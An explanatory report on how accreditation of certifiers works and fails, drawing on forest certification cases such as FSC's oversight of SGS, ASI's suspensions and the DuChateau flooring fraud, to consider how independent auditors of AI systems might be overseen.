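# Who checks the AI auditors: accreditation failures in forest, fishery and organic certification and what they imply for AI

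## How accreditation works and how it can fail

Certification is a way of vouching for something buyers cannot easily inspect themselves. A company, the client, asks an outside body, the certifier, to check its product or the way it runs its business against a written standard. If the certifier finds that the company meets the standard, it issues a certificate. Shoppers see the results as labels on paper, fish and organic food. Businesses ask each other for similar certificates on quality management and data security.

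Few people who rely on a certificate can judge whether the certifier was competent or honest, so accreditation is meant to provide that judgement. An accreditor examines certifiers, approves those it considers competent and impartial, and can later suspend or withdraw its approval. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards organisations CEN-CENELEC on how this system might apply to AI, calls accreditation "the last level of public control".

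AI is now acquiring both layers. The EU AI Act assigns some assessments to notified bodies, certifiers that a member state has designated to carry out checks required by EU law. Recent US laws and bills provide for independent verification organizations, AI auditors that a government designates or licenses. Some developers also buy voluntary certificates. In each case, somebody has to decide which auditors deserve trust, and that decision can be wrong even when the rules for AI developers are good.

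### From standard to certificate to accreditor

Larkfield, a hypothetical company, sells software that ranks job applicants. Before signing a contract, a large employer wants evidence that Larkfield controls the risk of unfair or mistaken rankings, so Larkfield seeks a certificate.

Certification starts with a standard. The scheme owner develops and maintains the certification scheme, and may be a government authority, a trade association or even the certifier itself. The later stages mostly test whether people applied the standard properly. An accreditor must have a procedure for deciding whether a scheme is suitable for accreditation, but a vague or undemanding standard can still lead to a valid certificate even when everyone does their job.

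Larkfield can then seek either of two kinds of certificate. A product certificate would cover the ranking software. Certifiers that issue these follow ISO/IEC 17065 (*Conformity assessment*, 2012), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. They must act impartially and sign an enforceable contract with each client, and they may not design, make or maintain the product or advise the client on it. A management-system certificate would cover how the company assigns responsibility for risks, tests new versions and handles complaints. Certifiers of management systems follow a related standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1 (*Conformity assessment*, 2015). They must use competent auditors, record and reduce threats to their impartiality, and keep authority over their own decisions.

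CEN-CENELEC identify ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, as the preferred standard for outside assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. With software, a product certificate has less of an advantage over a management-system certificate than it seems to. According to the same report, notified bodies under the older EU medical device rules expected to audit the manufacturer's full quality system whenever a device contained software, because nobody can test software exhaustively.

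Larkfield asks several certifiers for quotes, picks one and signs a contract. The auditors read documents, interview engineers and check a sample of test records, and the certifier then grants or refuses the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that any such audit relies on sampling and so cannot guarantee full conformity. The client remains responsible for meeting the standard. Certifying a faulty system therefore does not in itself prove that the certifier did anything wrong.

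Accreditors oversee certifiers and must themselves follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, *Conformity assessment* (2017). An accreditor must be impartial, may not offer certification or consultancy itself, and must leave most decisions about a certifier's status to people who did not assess it. It must assess a sample of each certifier's work at least every two years and reassess the whole accreditation within five years.

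An accreditor's assessors review the certifier's files, visit its offices and carry out witness assessments, in which they watch the certifier conduct an audit. Under ISO/IEC 17011 (2017), the accreditor confirms the date and plan with the certifier beforehand, and names the assessors early enough for the certifier to object to any of them. The standard permits unannounced visits but does not require them. An auditor who knows that an assessor is watching has good reason to be careful, so a good witness assessment is fair evidence that the certifier can audit well, but weaker evidence that it does so when unobserved.

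An assessor may well never come to Larkfield, since the accreditor sees only a sample. Certifiers are not allowed to use the accreditor's symbol to suggest that the accreditor has approved the product, but a customer who sees the symbol on a certificate could easily think it has.

When assessors find faults, the accreditor sets a deadline for the certifier to analyse the cause and correct the faults. If the certifier fails to do so, the accreditor can impose a suspension, which ISO/IEC define as temporary restrictions on all or part of the accreditation. A suspension often bars a certifier from taking new clients while its existing certificates stay valid. Withdrawal cancels the accreditation altogether.

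### Who reviews the accreditor

An accreditor review is an outside examination of the accreditor itself. Other accreditors usually carry it out, though government auditors or a specially appointed panel may do so instead. IAF/ILAC (2025), the two international associations that long ran this system, published rules for it in September 2025, to become mandatory 18 months later. Every four years, a team of evaluators from other accreditors reads files and watches the accreditor's assessors at work. Larkfield could therefore one day have three outside organisations in its meeting room: the certifier auditing it, the accreditor watching the certifier, and a foreign accreditor watching them both.

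Some rules protect the review's independence. Most members of a re-evaluation team must be new since the last full evaluation, and the evaluators take no part in the final decision. Other rules are weaker. The team picks which assessments to watch, but from a list that the accreditor under review supplies. Outsiders learn whether an accreditor has kept its status but seldom learn why, because the reports are confidential. With the managing committee's support, an accreditor can have its own report shown, but only to specific interested parties.

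The regional groups that organise these reviews are also evaluated. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* listed the next re-evaluation of European Accreditation, the European group, for July 2026. But according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), one new body replaced IAF and ILAC on 1 January 2026 and kept peer evaluation against 17011 as its basis. Passing brings recognition abroad, which UKAS, the British accreditor, promotes with the slogan "Accredited once, accepted everywhere".

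That slogan overstates the powers at the top of the chain. The highest reviewer in the system is an association of the organisations it reviews, and states decide how much its decisions count. DAkkS (2026), the German national accreditor, notes that recognition follows only where a state refers to the international arrangement in law or the parties to a voluntary scheme do so by contract. DAkkS attended the new body's April 2026 meeting as an observer. It had declared that it intended to join, but the decision lay with the German economics ministry and depended on changes to the statutes. European Accreditation's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026) reports that the amendments put forward for a vote in June included a clause giving national law precedence over the body's own requirements.

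### Who pays and who can dismiss whom

The contracts and rules behind 17021-1, 17011 and the peer evaluations distribute money and power in this way:

| Link | Who pays | Power of the overseer | Power of the party under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier over client | The client pays the certifier | Refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate | Hire another certifier |
| Accreditor over certifier | The certifier pays the accreditor's fees | Suspend, reduce or withdraw accreditation | Object to assessors, appeal, or apply to another accreditor where there is one |
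| Peer accreditors over accreditor | Each accreditor contributes staff to review the others | Suspend recognition for up to six months, or withdraw it | Object to evaluators, appeal, and later help to review its reviewers |

The table does not include the employer that relies on Larkfield's certificate or the job applicants. They do not pay directly for any of the checking and cannot dismiss anyone. But they can complain to an accreditor about a certifier's work, as any person or organisation can under ISO/IEC 17011.

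Certifiers are paid by the clients they audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls this payment "a potential threat to impartiality", and its examples of intimidation include a threat to replace the auditor. The standard keeps the payment but adds safeguards, such as conflict-of-interest procedures and consultation with interested parties. The threat is greater when a certifier depends heavily on one client. Accredia (2020), the Italian national accreditor, lists as a risk a certifier that works for a single client or mainly for one important client, and names closer surveillance among the responses. This matters for AI because a certifier that specialised in the most advanced models would have very few possible clients.

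An accreditor's position is slightly better than a certifier's, because it rarely goes out of business after losing one client, whereas a certifier can if it loses its accreditation. But an accreditor still loses income when it withdraws an accreditation, and the loss may be serious for a small accreditor with two or three large certifiers.

### Three kinds of accreditor

A certifier's freedom to leave its accreditor depends on who appointed the accreditor. In the European Union, each member state names a single national accreditor, such as DAkkS in Germany, so a certifier that dislikes its findings has little opportunity to switch to a more lenient one. But if the national accreditor is slow or short of experts in a new field, certifiers and the public have no ready substitute.

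Scheme owners can instead appoint a private accreditor for their own label. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which owns a label for wood and paper, and the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which owns one for wild-caught fish, both rely on a private company, Assurance Services International. Such an accreditor can build detailed knowledge of one industry, and the scheme owner can replace it if it performs badly. But a scheme owner that earns fees from the use of its label gains from having many certificate holders, and it may not welcome an accreditor that stops a large certifier from issuing certificates.

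A third arrangement puts accreditation in a government department. The US Department of Agriculture writes the national organic rules and also accredits the certifiers that apply them. It has legal powers that a private company lacks, and it answers to legislators and government auditors. It may also have a duty to promote the industry. Under 17011, an accreditor inside a larger organisation must operate impartially, and no other organisation may have the right to approve its decisions. However, a department that stays outside the international arrangements is not peer-evaluated against these requirements.

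Government auditors commonly publish their findings, while peer evaluators keep their reports confidential. A long public list of failings at a government accreditor may therefore show only that someone examined it and was free to publish the results.

### Shopping, capture and lax oversight

Auditor shopping means choosing or changing certifiers to get a more favourable result. Certifiers can do the same with accreditors where they have a choice. A change of certifier does not by itself prove shopping, because the new certifier may be cheaper or have auditors who speak the right language, and the old one may have left the market or lost its accreditation. The evidence would be stronger if one certifier refused Larkfield, Larkfield changed nothing, and a second certifier passed it. Documents showing why Larkfield moved would be better still. In market-wide data, the signs of shopping would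 be that clients leave more often after bad findings than after good ones, and move to certifiers that report fewer faults in comparable clients. It is hard to establish that clients are comparable, because a certifier with few findings may simply have better clients.

Capture occurs when a certifier, accreditor or rule-maker comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to check. It can happen without bribery, since staff who hope to work for a client, or who have dealt with the same few managers for years, can gradually adopt the client's view. Showing capture requires evidence that the interest influenced the decision, such as a manager overruling an auditor after a client complained, or a rule changing at the request of the firms it constrained. Selective leniency is another sign, because a shortage of staff is a poor explanation for an accreditor being strict with small certifiers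 and lenient with the ones that supply most of its income.

An accreditor can be lax without anyone influencing it. It may fail to look for problems, to find them or to act on them, and the records can show which. It failed to look if it skipped visits or witness assessments that were due. It failed to find problems if it made the visits but missed what journalists or rival experts found at the same site in the same period. It failed to act if its own files contain the problem and the deadline for correction passed without consequence. If such lapses affect large and small certifiers equally and coincide with staff vacancies or a tight budget, there is little reason to suspect capture.

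Certifier shopping, lax accreditation and capture often occur together. Shopping is easier where an accreditor is lax, and a captured accreditor will look lax from outside. But the remedies differ. More assessors would help an understaffed accreditor but do little for a captured one. Taking the choice of certifier away from the client would hinder shopping, but the accreditor would still miss visits. Some bad certificates involve none of these failures, because the client deceived a competent certifier whose accreditor had done its job.

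### Two illustrations in numbers

Both of the following examples use invented figures.

*Illustration 1: trying several certifiers.* Suppose that Larkfield's system does not meet the standard, and that each certifier independently has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it. Larkfield applies to three certifiers without telling them about each other, and shows its customer only a favourable result. The chance that all three refuse is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one pass is 27.1%. With seven certifiers it would exceed half. Larkfield gains this advantage by discarding the refusals, even though no certifier is dishonest or unusually careless. Secrecy helps Larkfield because a certifier that knew of two earlier refusals would know where to look for problems.

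The example makes the strong assumption that certifiers' errors are independent. If all certifiers use the same test methods and share the same blind spots, their errors are correlated. In the extreme case they all pass the system or all refuse it, and Larkfield's chance of passing stays at 10% however many it tries. Shopping around then doesn't help Larkfield, but getting a second opinion doesn't protect the public either. The example also ignores the price of each audit and that Larkfield might repair its system after the first refusal, which is what certification is meant to achieve.

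*Illustration 2.* Suppose a certifier expects to earn an extra $60,000 by being lenient, through clients it keeps or attracts, and that a suspension would cost it $1 million. If the chance of detection and suspension is 5%, the expected loss is $50,000, so the certifier gains an average of $10,000 by being lenient. At 10%, the expected loss is $100,000, so it loses an average of $40,000. It breaks even at 6%.

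In this example, an accreditor deters leniency only if it suspends enough of the lenient certifiers it discovers. If it discovers 10% of them but suspends only half of those, the chance of suspension is back at 5%, and leniency is profitable again. The size of the penalty matters just as much. If existing certificates stay valid during a suspension, the certifier keeps much of its income. Suspension then costs it $400,000, and the break-even chance of suspension rises to 15%.

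This calculation leaves out legal liability and reputation. Liability would make leniency more expensive if injured customers could sue the certifier. The effect of reputation is less certain, because buyers may stop trusting a certifier known for easy audits, while some clients may seek it out for that reason. Certifiers also don't know the odds of being caught, so they guess, probably based on what happened to the last certifier that got into trouble.

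### Why look at forests, fish and food

Replacing these invented figures with real ones would require years of AI audits, a number of exposed failures and some reviews of the accreditors involved, and almost none of that exists. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard that adapts the general rules for management-system certifiers to AI, was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC published their report in December 2024. Accreditors can therefore have applied the finished standard for no more than two years, which is less than half of a five-year accreditation cycle and at most half of one round of peer evaluation.

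Forest, fishery and organic certification have been running for decades. Their certifiers are private bodies that clients choose and pay, as Larkfield would, and all three kinds of certification have had public disputes over certificates that critics thought undeserved. Some accreditors have suspended certifiers, and outside reviewers have examined an accreditor and published the results. These cases are a poor guide to how well anyone can audit an AI system, because a forest auditor can go back to the same stand of trees a year later, whereas a developer may have replaced its model several times by then. They are more useful for learning what a certifier does when its client can leave, and how long an accreditor takes to respond when the certifier gets it wrong.

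## Forest certification: how an accreditor disciplined its certifiers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), set up in 1993, has two main kinds of certificate. A forest management certificate covers how a company runs a forest, and a chain-of-custody certificate covers the sawmills, printers and traders that handle the wood afterwards. For both, the client chooses and pays its certifier. FSC writes the standards but issues no certificates.

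### FSC as its own accreditor

For roughly its first decade, FSC was also the accreditor. Its secretariat approved certifiers, monitored their work and sent them corrective action requests, formal demands to fix a fault. Counsell and Loraas (2002) reviewed the secretariat's monitoring reports in *Trading in Credibility*, written for the Rainforest Foundation, a charity that supports forest peoples. They found that certifiers had left many corrective action requests unanswered for years.

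The largest backlog they describe belonged to SGS, an inspection company based in Switzerland, which had 50 requests outstanding at the start of 2001. One from 1999 required SGS to write annual internal audits into its procedures manual, and another from that year concerned how it decided whether to certify a forest. FSC did not visit SGS's office during 2001. It issued 17 more requests and gave the company until 2002 to deal with the old ones. During 2001, the number outstanding against SmartWood, another certifier, rose from nine to fourteen.

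FSC had found and recorded these faults, so its main failure was not acting on them. Counsell and Loraas suggest several reasons. FSC's accreditation manual mentioned termination, fines and "other actions", but the details had been "under development" since 1998, and FSC had suspended a certifier only once. The contract between FSC and its certifiers was secret, and one of the report's authors had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see it. It allowed for compensation if FSC's negligence or errors cost a certifier money, and Counsell and Loraas thought the secretariat probably feared a long and expensive lawsuit.

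They also argued that FSC was pursuing fast growth, which gave it a reason to tolerate generous certifiers. That would be a form of capture, but the evidence for it is weaker. The secretariat had internal troubles in 2001 and 2002 and acknowledged that its follow-up had been inadequate, and a disorganised office would have left much the same records. The Rainforest Foundation was a committed critic, and campaigners supplied many of its case studies. The counts of overdue requests are harder to dismiss, because they come from FSC's own documents. *Sting's forest lobby attacks 'green' timber trade*, in The Independent, reported that FSC promised to investigate any human rights abuses and asked the foundation for details.

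### A separate company with the same owner

FSC then moved accreditation into a separate company, Accreditation Services International (ASI). FSC (2026) dates this to 2005, but *ASI*, a profile by the City of Bonn, where the company is based, gives 2006. ASI later changed "Accreditation" in its name to "Assurance", partly to avoid confusion with the statutory role of DAkkS, Germany's national accreditor. It now also oversees certifiers for several other labels, including the main one for wild-caught fish.

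The accreditor was not fully separate from the scheme owner, FSC. According to ASI North America's *Governance*, the company belongs to FSC and is a sister of the German ASI. Sister companies share a parent, so FSC also owns the accreditor that is supposed to be strict with the scheme's certifiers. ASI North America has a separate committee for accreditation decisions, which puts some distance between FSC and individual cases.

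Certifiers sign a contract with ASI and pay it according to a fee schedule. FSC also commissions work from ASI, such as an investigation into the protection of isolated Indigenous peoples in Peru. Every year FSC evaluates ASI against indicators set under their contract, including how many planned assessments ASI completed and how quickly it spotted risks. FSC also considers how certifiers perceive ASI's performance. An accreditor that needs good ratings from the companies it disciplines has a reason to be lenient, although certifiers may have fair complaints about slow or incompetent assessors.

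Outside review of ASI comes mainly from ISEAL, an association for sustainability standards to which ASI belongs. ISEAL's *Assurance Services International* summarises an independent evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors. The evaluators looked at all of ASI's programmes and procedures and watched a sample of its assessments. They concluded that ASI conformed overall, and ASI afterwards recruited more staff to review risks and tightened its rules on qualifying assessors for new schemes. The public summary is short, but most national accreditors release less about their peer evaluations. It mostly covers whether ASI's system is sound, and ASI could have a sound system and still make weak decisions about a particular certifier.

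Greenpeace doubted the results. Its report *Holding the Line* said that FSC members and others had seen or suspected problems with certifiers' audits and with ASI's ability to correct them. FSC has been slow to formalize how it works with ASI. Its members voted for formal requirements in 2022, but FSC did not begin drafting them until December 2025.

### SGS stops taking new forests

SGS was still ASI's biggest problem in 2008. At its peak, SGS's programme had covered close to half of all FSC-certified forest area, according to Preferred by Nature's *SGS moratorium* (2008). Preferred by Nature, then called NEPCon, is a certifier too, so it is not neutral about SGS, but it cites FSC and ASI's audit reports.

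In May 2008 ASI suspended SGS in Poland, barring it from issuing new certificates or reissuing existing ones there, for either forests or chains of custody. Several other ASI audits had found that SGS was breaking the rules for certifiers. On 29 May SGS stopped taking new forest management clients altogether. FSC called this a "business decision to adopt an open-ended moratorium" in a statement quoted by TTJ, a timber trade journal.

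SGS imposed the wider halt on itself and chose mild terms. It continued to sign new chain-of-custody contracts, and outside Poland it went on renewing existing forest certificates, so it could keep all its forest clients there. In Poland, where ASI set the terms, SGS could not reissue certificates, so it stood to lose clients as their certificates came up for renewal.

More than seven years had passed since SGS began 2001 with 50 requests outstanding. Neither Preferred by Nature nor TTJ lists the individual faults of 2008, so they may have differed from the earlier ones. But FSC and then ASI had been reporting problems at SGS for most of a decade, while SGS kept issuing certificates. The pressure did eventually work. SGS, which had once dominated the scheme, stopped taking new forest clients after critical audits, and it probably would not have done so if it had thought ASI was no threat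 to it.

It is less clear what the clients did. Preferred by Nature estimated that SGS had lost close to half its market share since the start of the century, so a large part of the decline came before the moratorium. It did not name the certifiers that gained. SGS's share could also have fallen without any clients leaving, if rivals signed up most of the newly certified forests. Even if clients left, they may have wanted a certificate with a better reputation, which is the opposite of auditor shopping. SGS itself survived, and ASI North America's *SGS Société Générale de Surveillance SA* lists it as accredited for forest management in most of the world, though not in Brazil, under an accreditation dating from August 2012.

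### What later suspensions stopped

ASI has since formally suspended several certifiers, including the French inspection company Bureau Veritas (FSC Canada, 2014) and the British certifier BM Trada (FSC UK, 2020). It also suspended Russian Register in India, according to a notice from FSC Asia Pacific. FSC Asia Pacific (2025) explains why ASI acted against every certifier working in Myanmar.

| Case | Trigger | Delay | Sanction | Outcome |
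|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau Veritas, North and South America | Faults in its forest certification work | Notice gives no date for the findings | No new forest clients from 16 June 2014 | 37 existing certificates stayed valid if it fixed the faults within six months; notice predates the result |
| BM Trada, chain of custody | It missed a client's faults, then did too little to correct the problem | Witness assessment in 2019, suspension on 10 February 2020 | No new clients for up to six months | ASI extended the suspension, then lifted it on 14 September 2020 |
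| Russian Register, chain of custody in India | Serious breach of the impartiality rules | Notice gives no date for the findings | No new clients in India for up to six months | It kept 215 of India's roughly 1,400 certificates under surveillance; notice predates the result |
| All certifiers in Myanmar | Serious risk that several clients were breaking labour rules | About two years of assessments | Penalties for individual certifiers, then removal of Myanmar from their accreditation | Most clients lost their certificates temporarily; certifiers willing to stay would face closer oversight |

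A suspended certifier cannot take new clients but must keep auditing the ones it has. If ASI stopped those surveillance audits overnight, every client would either go unchecked or lose its certificate, including those that had done nothing wrong. BM Trada was suspended for failing to notice what an existing client was doing wrong, yet it remained responsible for auditing all its existing clients. A suspended certifier also keeps its current income, so it has less reason to fix its faults quickly.

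BM Trada's suspension lasted seven months, a month longer than the original maximum. The extension is mildly encouraging because the certifier evidently could not end the suspension just by waiting for the deadline to pass. It also shows that ASI reconsidered the case at six months instead of automatically withdrawing accreditation.

ASI caught Russian Register through an unannounced assessment, which gave the certifier no time to prepare.

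In Myanmar, ASI mostly prevented auditor shopping by acting against every certifier in the country. FSC had introduced labour requirements for chain-of-custody clients in 2021, which ban child and forced labour and protect workers' right to organise. ASI then spent about two years assessing the certifiers. If it had suspended them one at a time, clients could have moved to whichever was left. But companies in Myanmar that treat their workers properly may now lose their label along with the rest, and FSC loses whatever influence it had over the others.

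In December 2024 ASI suspended a certifier after finding evidence of "ghost audits", which FSC's *New public guidance from ASI on strengthening integrity in certification practices* (2025) defines as audits that a certifier claims to have done but did not. The guidance recommends checking audit evidence against online information and earlier audits, and watching for suspicious patterns in how quickly auditors submit reports. More recently, Soil Association Certification's *New certification integrity measures* disclosed that a subcontracted auditor in Türkiye had committed fraud. The certifier dismissed the subcontractor and agreed with ASI not to take new FSC clients in Türkiye during a review. SGS had also accepted a halt in 2008, but Soil Association Certification says it found this problem itself.

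FSC argues that oversight is working, pointing to a general fall in certifiers' major faults over the past decade, during which ASI began to focus its checks where it saw the most risk. Certifiers may well have improved, but the number of faults found also depends on how many assessments ASI carries out and how hard it looks. The figures also come from ASI and are published by FSC, which owns it. A better test would be to assess a random sample of certificates every few years, using the same method each time.

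### What ASI examined in Victoria

The suspension notices reveal little about what an accreditor does, but ASI (2025) describes a case in Australia in much more detail. The certifier was SCS Global Services, from California, and its client was Hancock Victorian Plantations, which manages nearly 240,000 hectares in Victoria and has held FSC certification since 2004. When SCS renewed the certificate after an audit in November 2023, it recorded two minor observations.

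Neighbours had told the company that the gullies in a block of plantation called Fellas Track contained patches of rainforest and slender tree-ferns, a critically endangered species. In April 2024 SCS received a complaint about the logging there. It wrote an investigation report in June and visited the site in February 2025, but the complainant was dissatisfied and took the complaint to ASI. ASI's investigators found that the company had broken eight of the detailed requirements in FSC's Australian standard.

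ASI then sent a team to Victoria for a compliance assessment. Unlike in a witness assessment, its assessors inspected the forest themselves and compared what they found with SCS's past audits, which SCS could no longer improve. The visit started on 30 June 2025, nearly 15 months after the original complaint. Over three days in the field, the lead assessor and a local expert saw 15 sites in 11 forests, some of which local critics had suggested. They also interviewed 25 of the company's staff and 13 outsiders, including ecologists, neighbours and council representatives.

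They traced much of the problem to how the company defined rainforest. The company recognised it largely by its canopy and used drones for an initial survey. The state's field guide relies on the mix of plant species, because some rainforest has lost its typical canopy trees, so someone has to walk through the gullies to identify it. The guide's author told ASI that the company's method would rarely, if ever, identify rainforest, even where it existed.

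SCS could have found this out. Its auditors had visited Fellas Track and interviewed several of the same people, and they had access to the same expert reports, but they did not record the eight breaches in any of their last three audits. Across those audits, SCS interviewed ten outsiders. None came from the Aboriginal groups that are the traditional owners of the land, and only one was among the 22 complainants listed in the company's records.

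ASI recorded one major fault, for the breaches SCS had missed, and two minor ones, for its handling of the complaint and its thin interviews. It let SCS keep its accreditation. ASI marked the major fault "on hold" in the report it finalised at the end of August. It called both minor faults temporary lapses, which understates the interview shortfall, since that ran through three years of audits.

This careful work is good evidence that ASI's assessors can find things a large and experienced certifier has missed. But it took determined neighbours to get the assessors there, and few other certified forests have residents who can recognise a rare fern and are willing to spend more than a year pursuing a complaint.

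### Changing certifiers

A client that dislikes its auditor's findings can look for another certifier. FSC has a written procedure for transferring certificates, and a draft discussed in FSC's *Public consultation on the general requirements for certification bodies and related procedures* (2025) would make it an annex to FSC's main standard for certifiers. Such a procedure can make it harder to switch to escape findings if the new certifier has to read the old audit reports and follow up on any faults the client has not fixed. It does much less to stop a client that drops its certificate and applies to another certifier as a newcomer.

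One Chinese maker of bamboo plywood did roughly that. FSC had blocked the company in 2022 for false claims about its products. According to FSC (2024), it got a new certificate under a different name and did not tell the new certifier about its history. FSC eventually noticed and extended the block by a year and a half. The transfer rules could not have helped, because the new certifier did not know about the company's past.

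The scheme owner may not learn why a client lost its certificate, even when the client keeps its name. RNZ's *Unanswered questions over why forestry giant Ernslaw One lost environment label* describes a journalist's attempt to find out why a New Zealand forestry company, an SGS client, had lost its certification. FSC replied that it was "not informed" of the suspension or the reasons for it. If FSC does not know the reasons, a rival certifier that relies on its records is unlikely to know them either.

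So FSC's transfer procedure does not prevent shopping, though it may discourage the kind that takes the least effort. It is unclear how common shopping is, but FSC could largely find out by checking whether clients leave more often after bad audits. This check would need forest audit data in a consistent form, which FSC's members voted for in 2017, according to its *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017).

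### Proposals to take the choice away

The Rainforest Foundation's 2002 report had proposed a much more drastic solution. Forest managers would apply to FSC and pay it directly, and FSC would appoint the assessors and decide on the certificate. Independent evaluators would check a sample of its decisions every year. This would have ended competition between certifiers for clients, but it would also have given all the certification income to an organisation that Counsell and Loraas accused of growing too fast and supervising too little. They accepted that their model would need new safeguards.

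The idea came back in 2017 as Motion 61 at FSC's General Assembly, where members vote in economic, environmental and social chambers. Supporters of a change argued that competing on price leads certifiers to spend less time on audits, soften their findings and try to keep clients happy. Preferred by Nature, reporting on the debate, listed possible remedies, including breaking the direct link between client and certifier, making clients change certifiers after a fixed period, and spreading the cost of certification along the supply chain. It also cited research by Short and colleagues, who found that audit teams reported fewer faults when a member had audited the supplier before.

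Certifiers were wary. In *Can CBs deliver independent audits?*, Coe (2017) gave the view of the Rainforest Alliance, then an FSC certifier. She wrote that FSC already required individual auditors to rotate, that many clients cared more about a good audit than a cheap one, and that an auditor who knew the client could work more efficiently. She argued that small certifiers might not survive the uncertainty if an outside body matched them with clients, and that clients in a voluntary scheme should be able to choose their certifier. She suggested setting a minimum number of auditor days and using standard report templates, so that ASI could spot trends.

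The worry about small certifiers depends on the design, since a body that assigned clients could also guarantee small certifiers a steady share of the work. Minimum auditor days would address rushed audits but leave the certifier as dependent on its client as before. A stronger objection, which Preferred by Nature also reported, is that decoupling could concentrate the risk. At present a bad certifier affects only its own clients, but a body that assigned all the auditors could damage the whole scheme if it did its job badly.

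The members passed a weaker final version of Motion 61 with 83% of the weighted vote. It asked FSC for an independent review of its auditing system and possible solutions to any problems the review found. Support was above 90% in the environmental and social chambers and 65% in the economic chamber, where companies with a financial interest in forestry and the timber trade vote.

FSC commissioned a report, and the 2021 assembly programme set aside two hours to discuss the motion (FSC, 2021). Earthsight, a campaign group that had organised an open letter calling for reform of FSC, had seen the report and described the outcome in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. By its account, the report acknowledged that direct payments to certifiers threatened the integrity of audits, and recommended more research into how widespread the problem was. Earthsight also reported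 that FSC's representatives pointed to the likely cost and the risk that few companies would take part, and that the meeting ended without a decision.

FSC had reason to worry about participation. A company that dislikes the way FSC assigns auditors can switch to a rival label or go without one, so a voluntary scheme has limited power to restrict its clients' choices. Companies don't have that option when the law requires the audit. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), another voluntary scheme, made no more progress than FSC. RSPO's *Delinking Auditors from the operations they audit* records that members voted 126 to 101 against a proposal merely to draw up procedures for separating auditors from the companies they audit.

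*M26 Improving Auditor Competence and Audit Quality in FSC*, a later FSC motion published by the tropical timber association ATIBT, called for better training for forest auditors, stronger oversight by ASI and another look at the relationship between ASI and FSC. It also asked FSC to keep any extra costs to clients reasonable.

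## Forest certification: false claims that passed separate audits

After wood leaves a certified forest, it may pass through a sawmill, a factory, an exporter and an importer, any of which could mix in uncertified wood. FSC uses chain-of-custody certification to prevent this. According to the certifier BM Certification, every company that takes legal ownership of a certified product and wants to pass on the certification claim needs its own certificate. An auditor checks that the certified wood coming in can account for the certified wood going out.

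Companies along the supply chain often use different certifiers, and each audit covers only one company. In a hypothetical example, a sawmill sells an importer 400 cubic metres of boards, of which only 100 come from certified forests. The sawmill records this correctly, but the importer records all 400 as certified.

| Company | Certified wood bought | Certified wood sold | Result of its own audit |
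|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | 100 m³ | 100 m³ | Books balance |
| Importer | 400 m³ | 400 m³ | Books balance |

Both companies pass their audits, although 300 cubic metres of ordinary wood are now labelled as certified. Detecting this requires comparing the sawmill's sales with the importer's purchases. The importer's auditor can ask for invoices, but if the importer has forged them, the auditor can find out only from the sawmill's records, and the sawmill is usually another certifier's client. Outsiders can't easily make the comparison either because, as Earthsight has pointed out, FSC requires certifiers to publish summaries of their forest audits but not of their chain-of-custody audits.

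### DuChateau's flooring

BM Trada certified DuChateau, a US flooring importer, and DNV certified its Chinese supplier, Zhejiang Yuhua. In August 2017 the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that had bought DuChateau flooring, complained to both certifiers and copied ASI. The group alleged that DuChateau was knowingly selling ordinary flooring as "FSC 100%", a claim that all the wood came from FSC-certified forests.

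According to ASI's *Investigation Report, IN-0803* (2018), DNV then visited Yuhua in September, while BM Trada recorded a fault at DuChateau and closed it a month later, after the company made corrections. When ASI reviewed the certifiers' work in October, it still saw problems with the invoices and labels, so it began comparing the two companies' records. An ASI official explained in FloorDaily's *DuChateau's FSC Certification Suspended* (2018) that Yuhua had reported selling much less certified flooring than DuChateau had reported buying.

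ASI made an unannounced visit to DuChateau in March 2018. It could not get an assessor to China in time, so DNV inspected Yuhua, its own client, on ASI's behalf. On 21 May, nine months after the complaint, FSC suspended both companies' licences to use its trademark. ASI estimated that DuChateau had passed on false claims for enough flooring to cover more than 60 American football fields.

The certifiers could have caught some of this without seeing each other's files. Over 70% of the products that DuChateau bought from Yuhua between January 2016 and September 2017 were invoiced without an "FSC 100%" claim, and BM Trada could have asked DuChateau for those invoices. DNV might have noticed on the factory floor that Yuhua had too little certified wood to fill all the labelled boxes it was packing. So the audits were probably weak as well as separate. ASI's public summary mentions no penalty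 for either certifier.

ASI could not establish whether Yuhua had acted alone or at DuChateau's request. DuChateau's chief executive denied ever knowingly misrepresenting its products, but ASI found that the company knew what a proper invoice claim looked like and accepted improper ones.

FSC barred DuChateau from changing auditors during the suspension, which closed off one route for auditor shopping. DuChateau gave up its certificate in July 2018 instead of making the corrections. It might then have waited out the year and reapplied without making them, but FSC blocked the company indefinitely, according to FloorDaily's *FSC Bans DuChateau from Certification; DuChateau Responds* (2018). A blocked company loses its trademark licence and cannot seek a new certificate until FSC lifts the block.

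### An Viet Phat's pellets

An Viet Phat Energy makes wood pellets in Vietnam, mainly as fuel for power stations. In March 2021 FSC and ASI began examining the Asian pellet trade. They had received allegations that uncertified manufacturers were making pellets with FSC claims, Timberbiz reported.

An Viet Phat's documents recorded purchases of "FSC 100%" raw material from certified suppliers in 2020. According to FSC (2022), checks at some of those suppliers showed that nobody had harvested the certified forests and that the suppliers had sold An Viet Phat no certified wood. FSC concluded that the company had created the documents itself, and in October 2022 blocked it for three and a half years.

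FSC did not explain in its announcement how closely SGS, An Viet Phat's certifier, had examined the purchase documents, so SGS may have been careless. But even a diligent certifier could have missed the fraud unless it had the time and the right to question the suppliers. An Viet Phat's papers appeared to account for its wood, and the suppliers' auditors had no reason to look for a sale that never took place.

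Argus Media's *FSC suspends Vietnamese wood pellet producer AVP* reports An Viet Phat's explanation, a mix-up of raw materials. That could explain uncertified wood in the pellets, but hardly documents recording sales that the suppliers had never made. FSC lifted the block in December 2023, after about a third of the original term, once the company had paid compensation and agreed to extra checks and its certifier had confirmed the corrections (FSC, 2024). Early release gives a blocked company a reason to cooperate, but it also makes the penalty for forging documents much lighter than it first appears.

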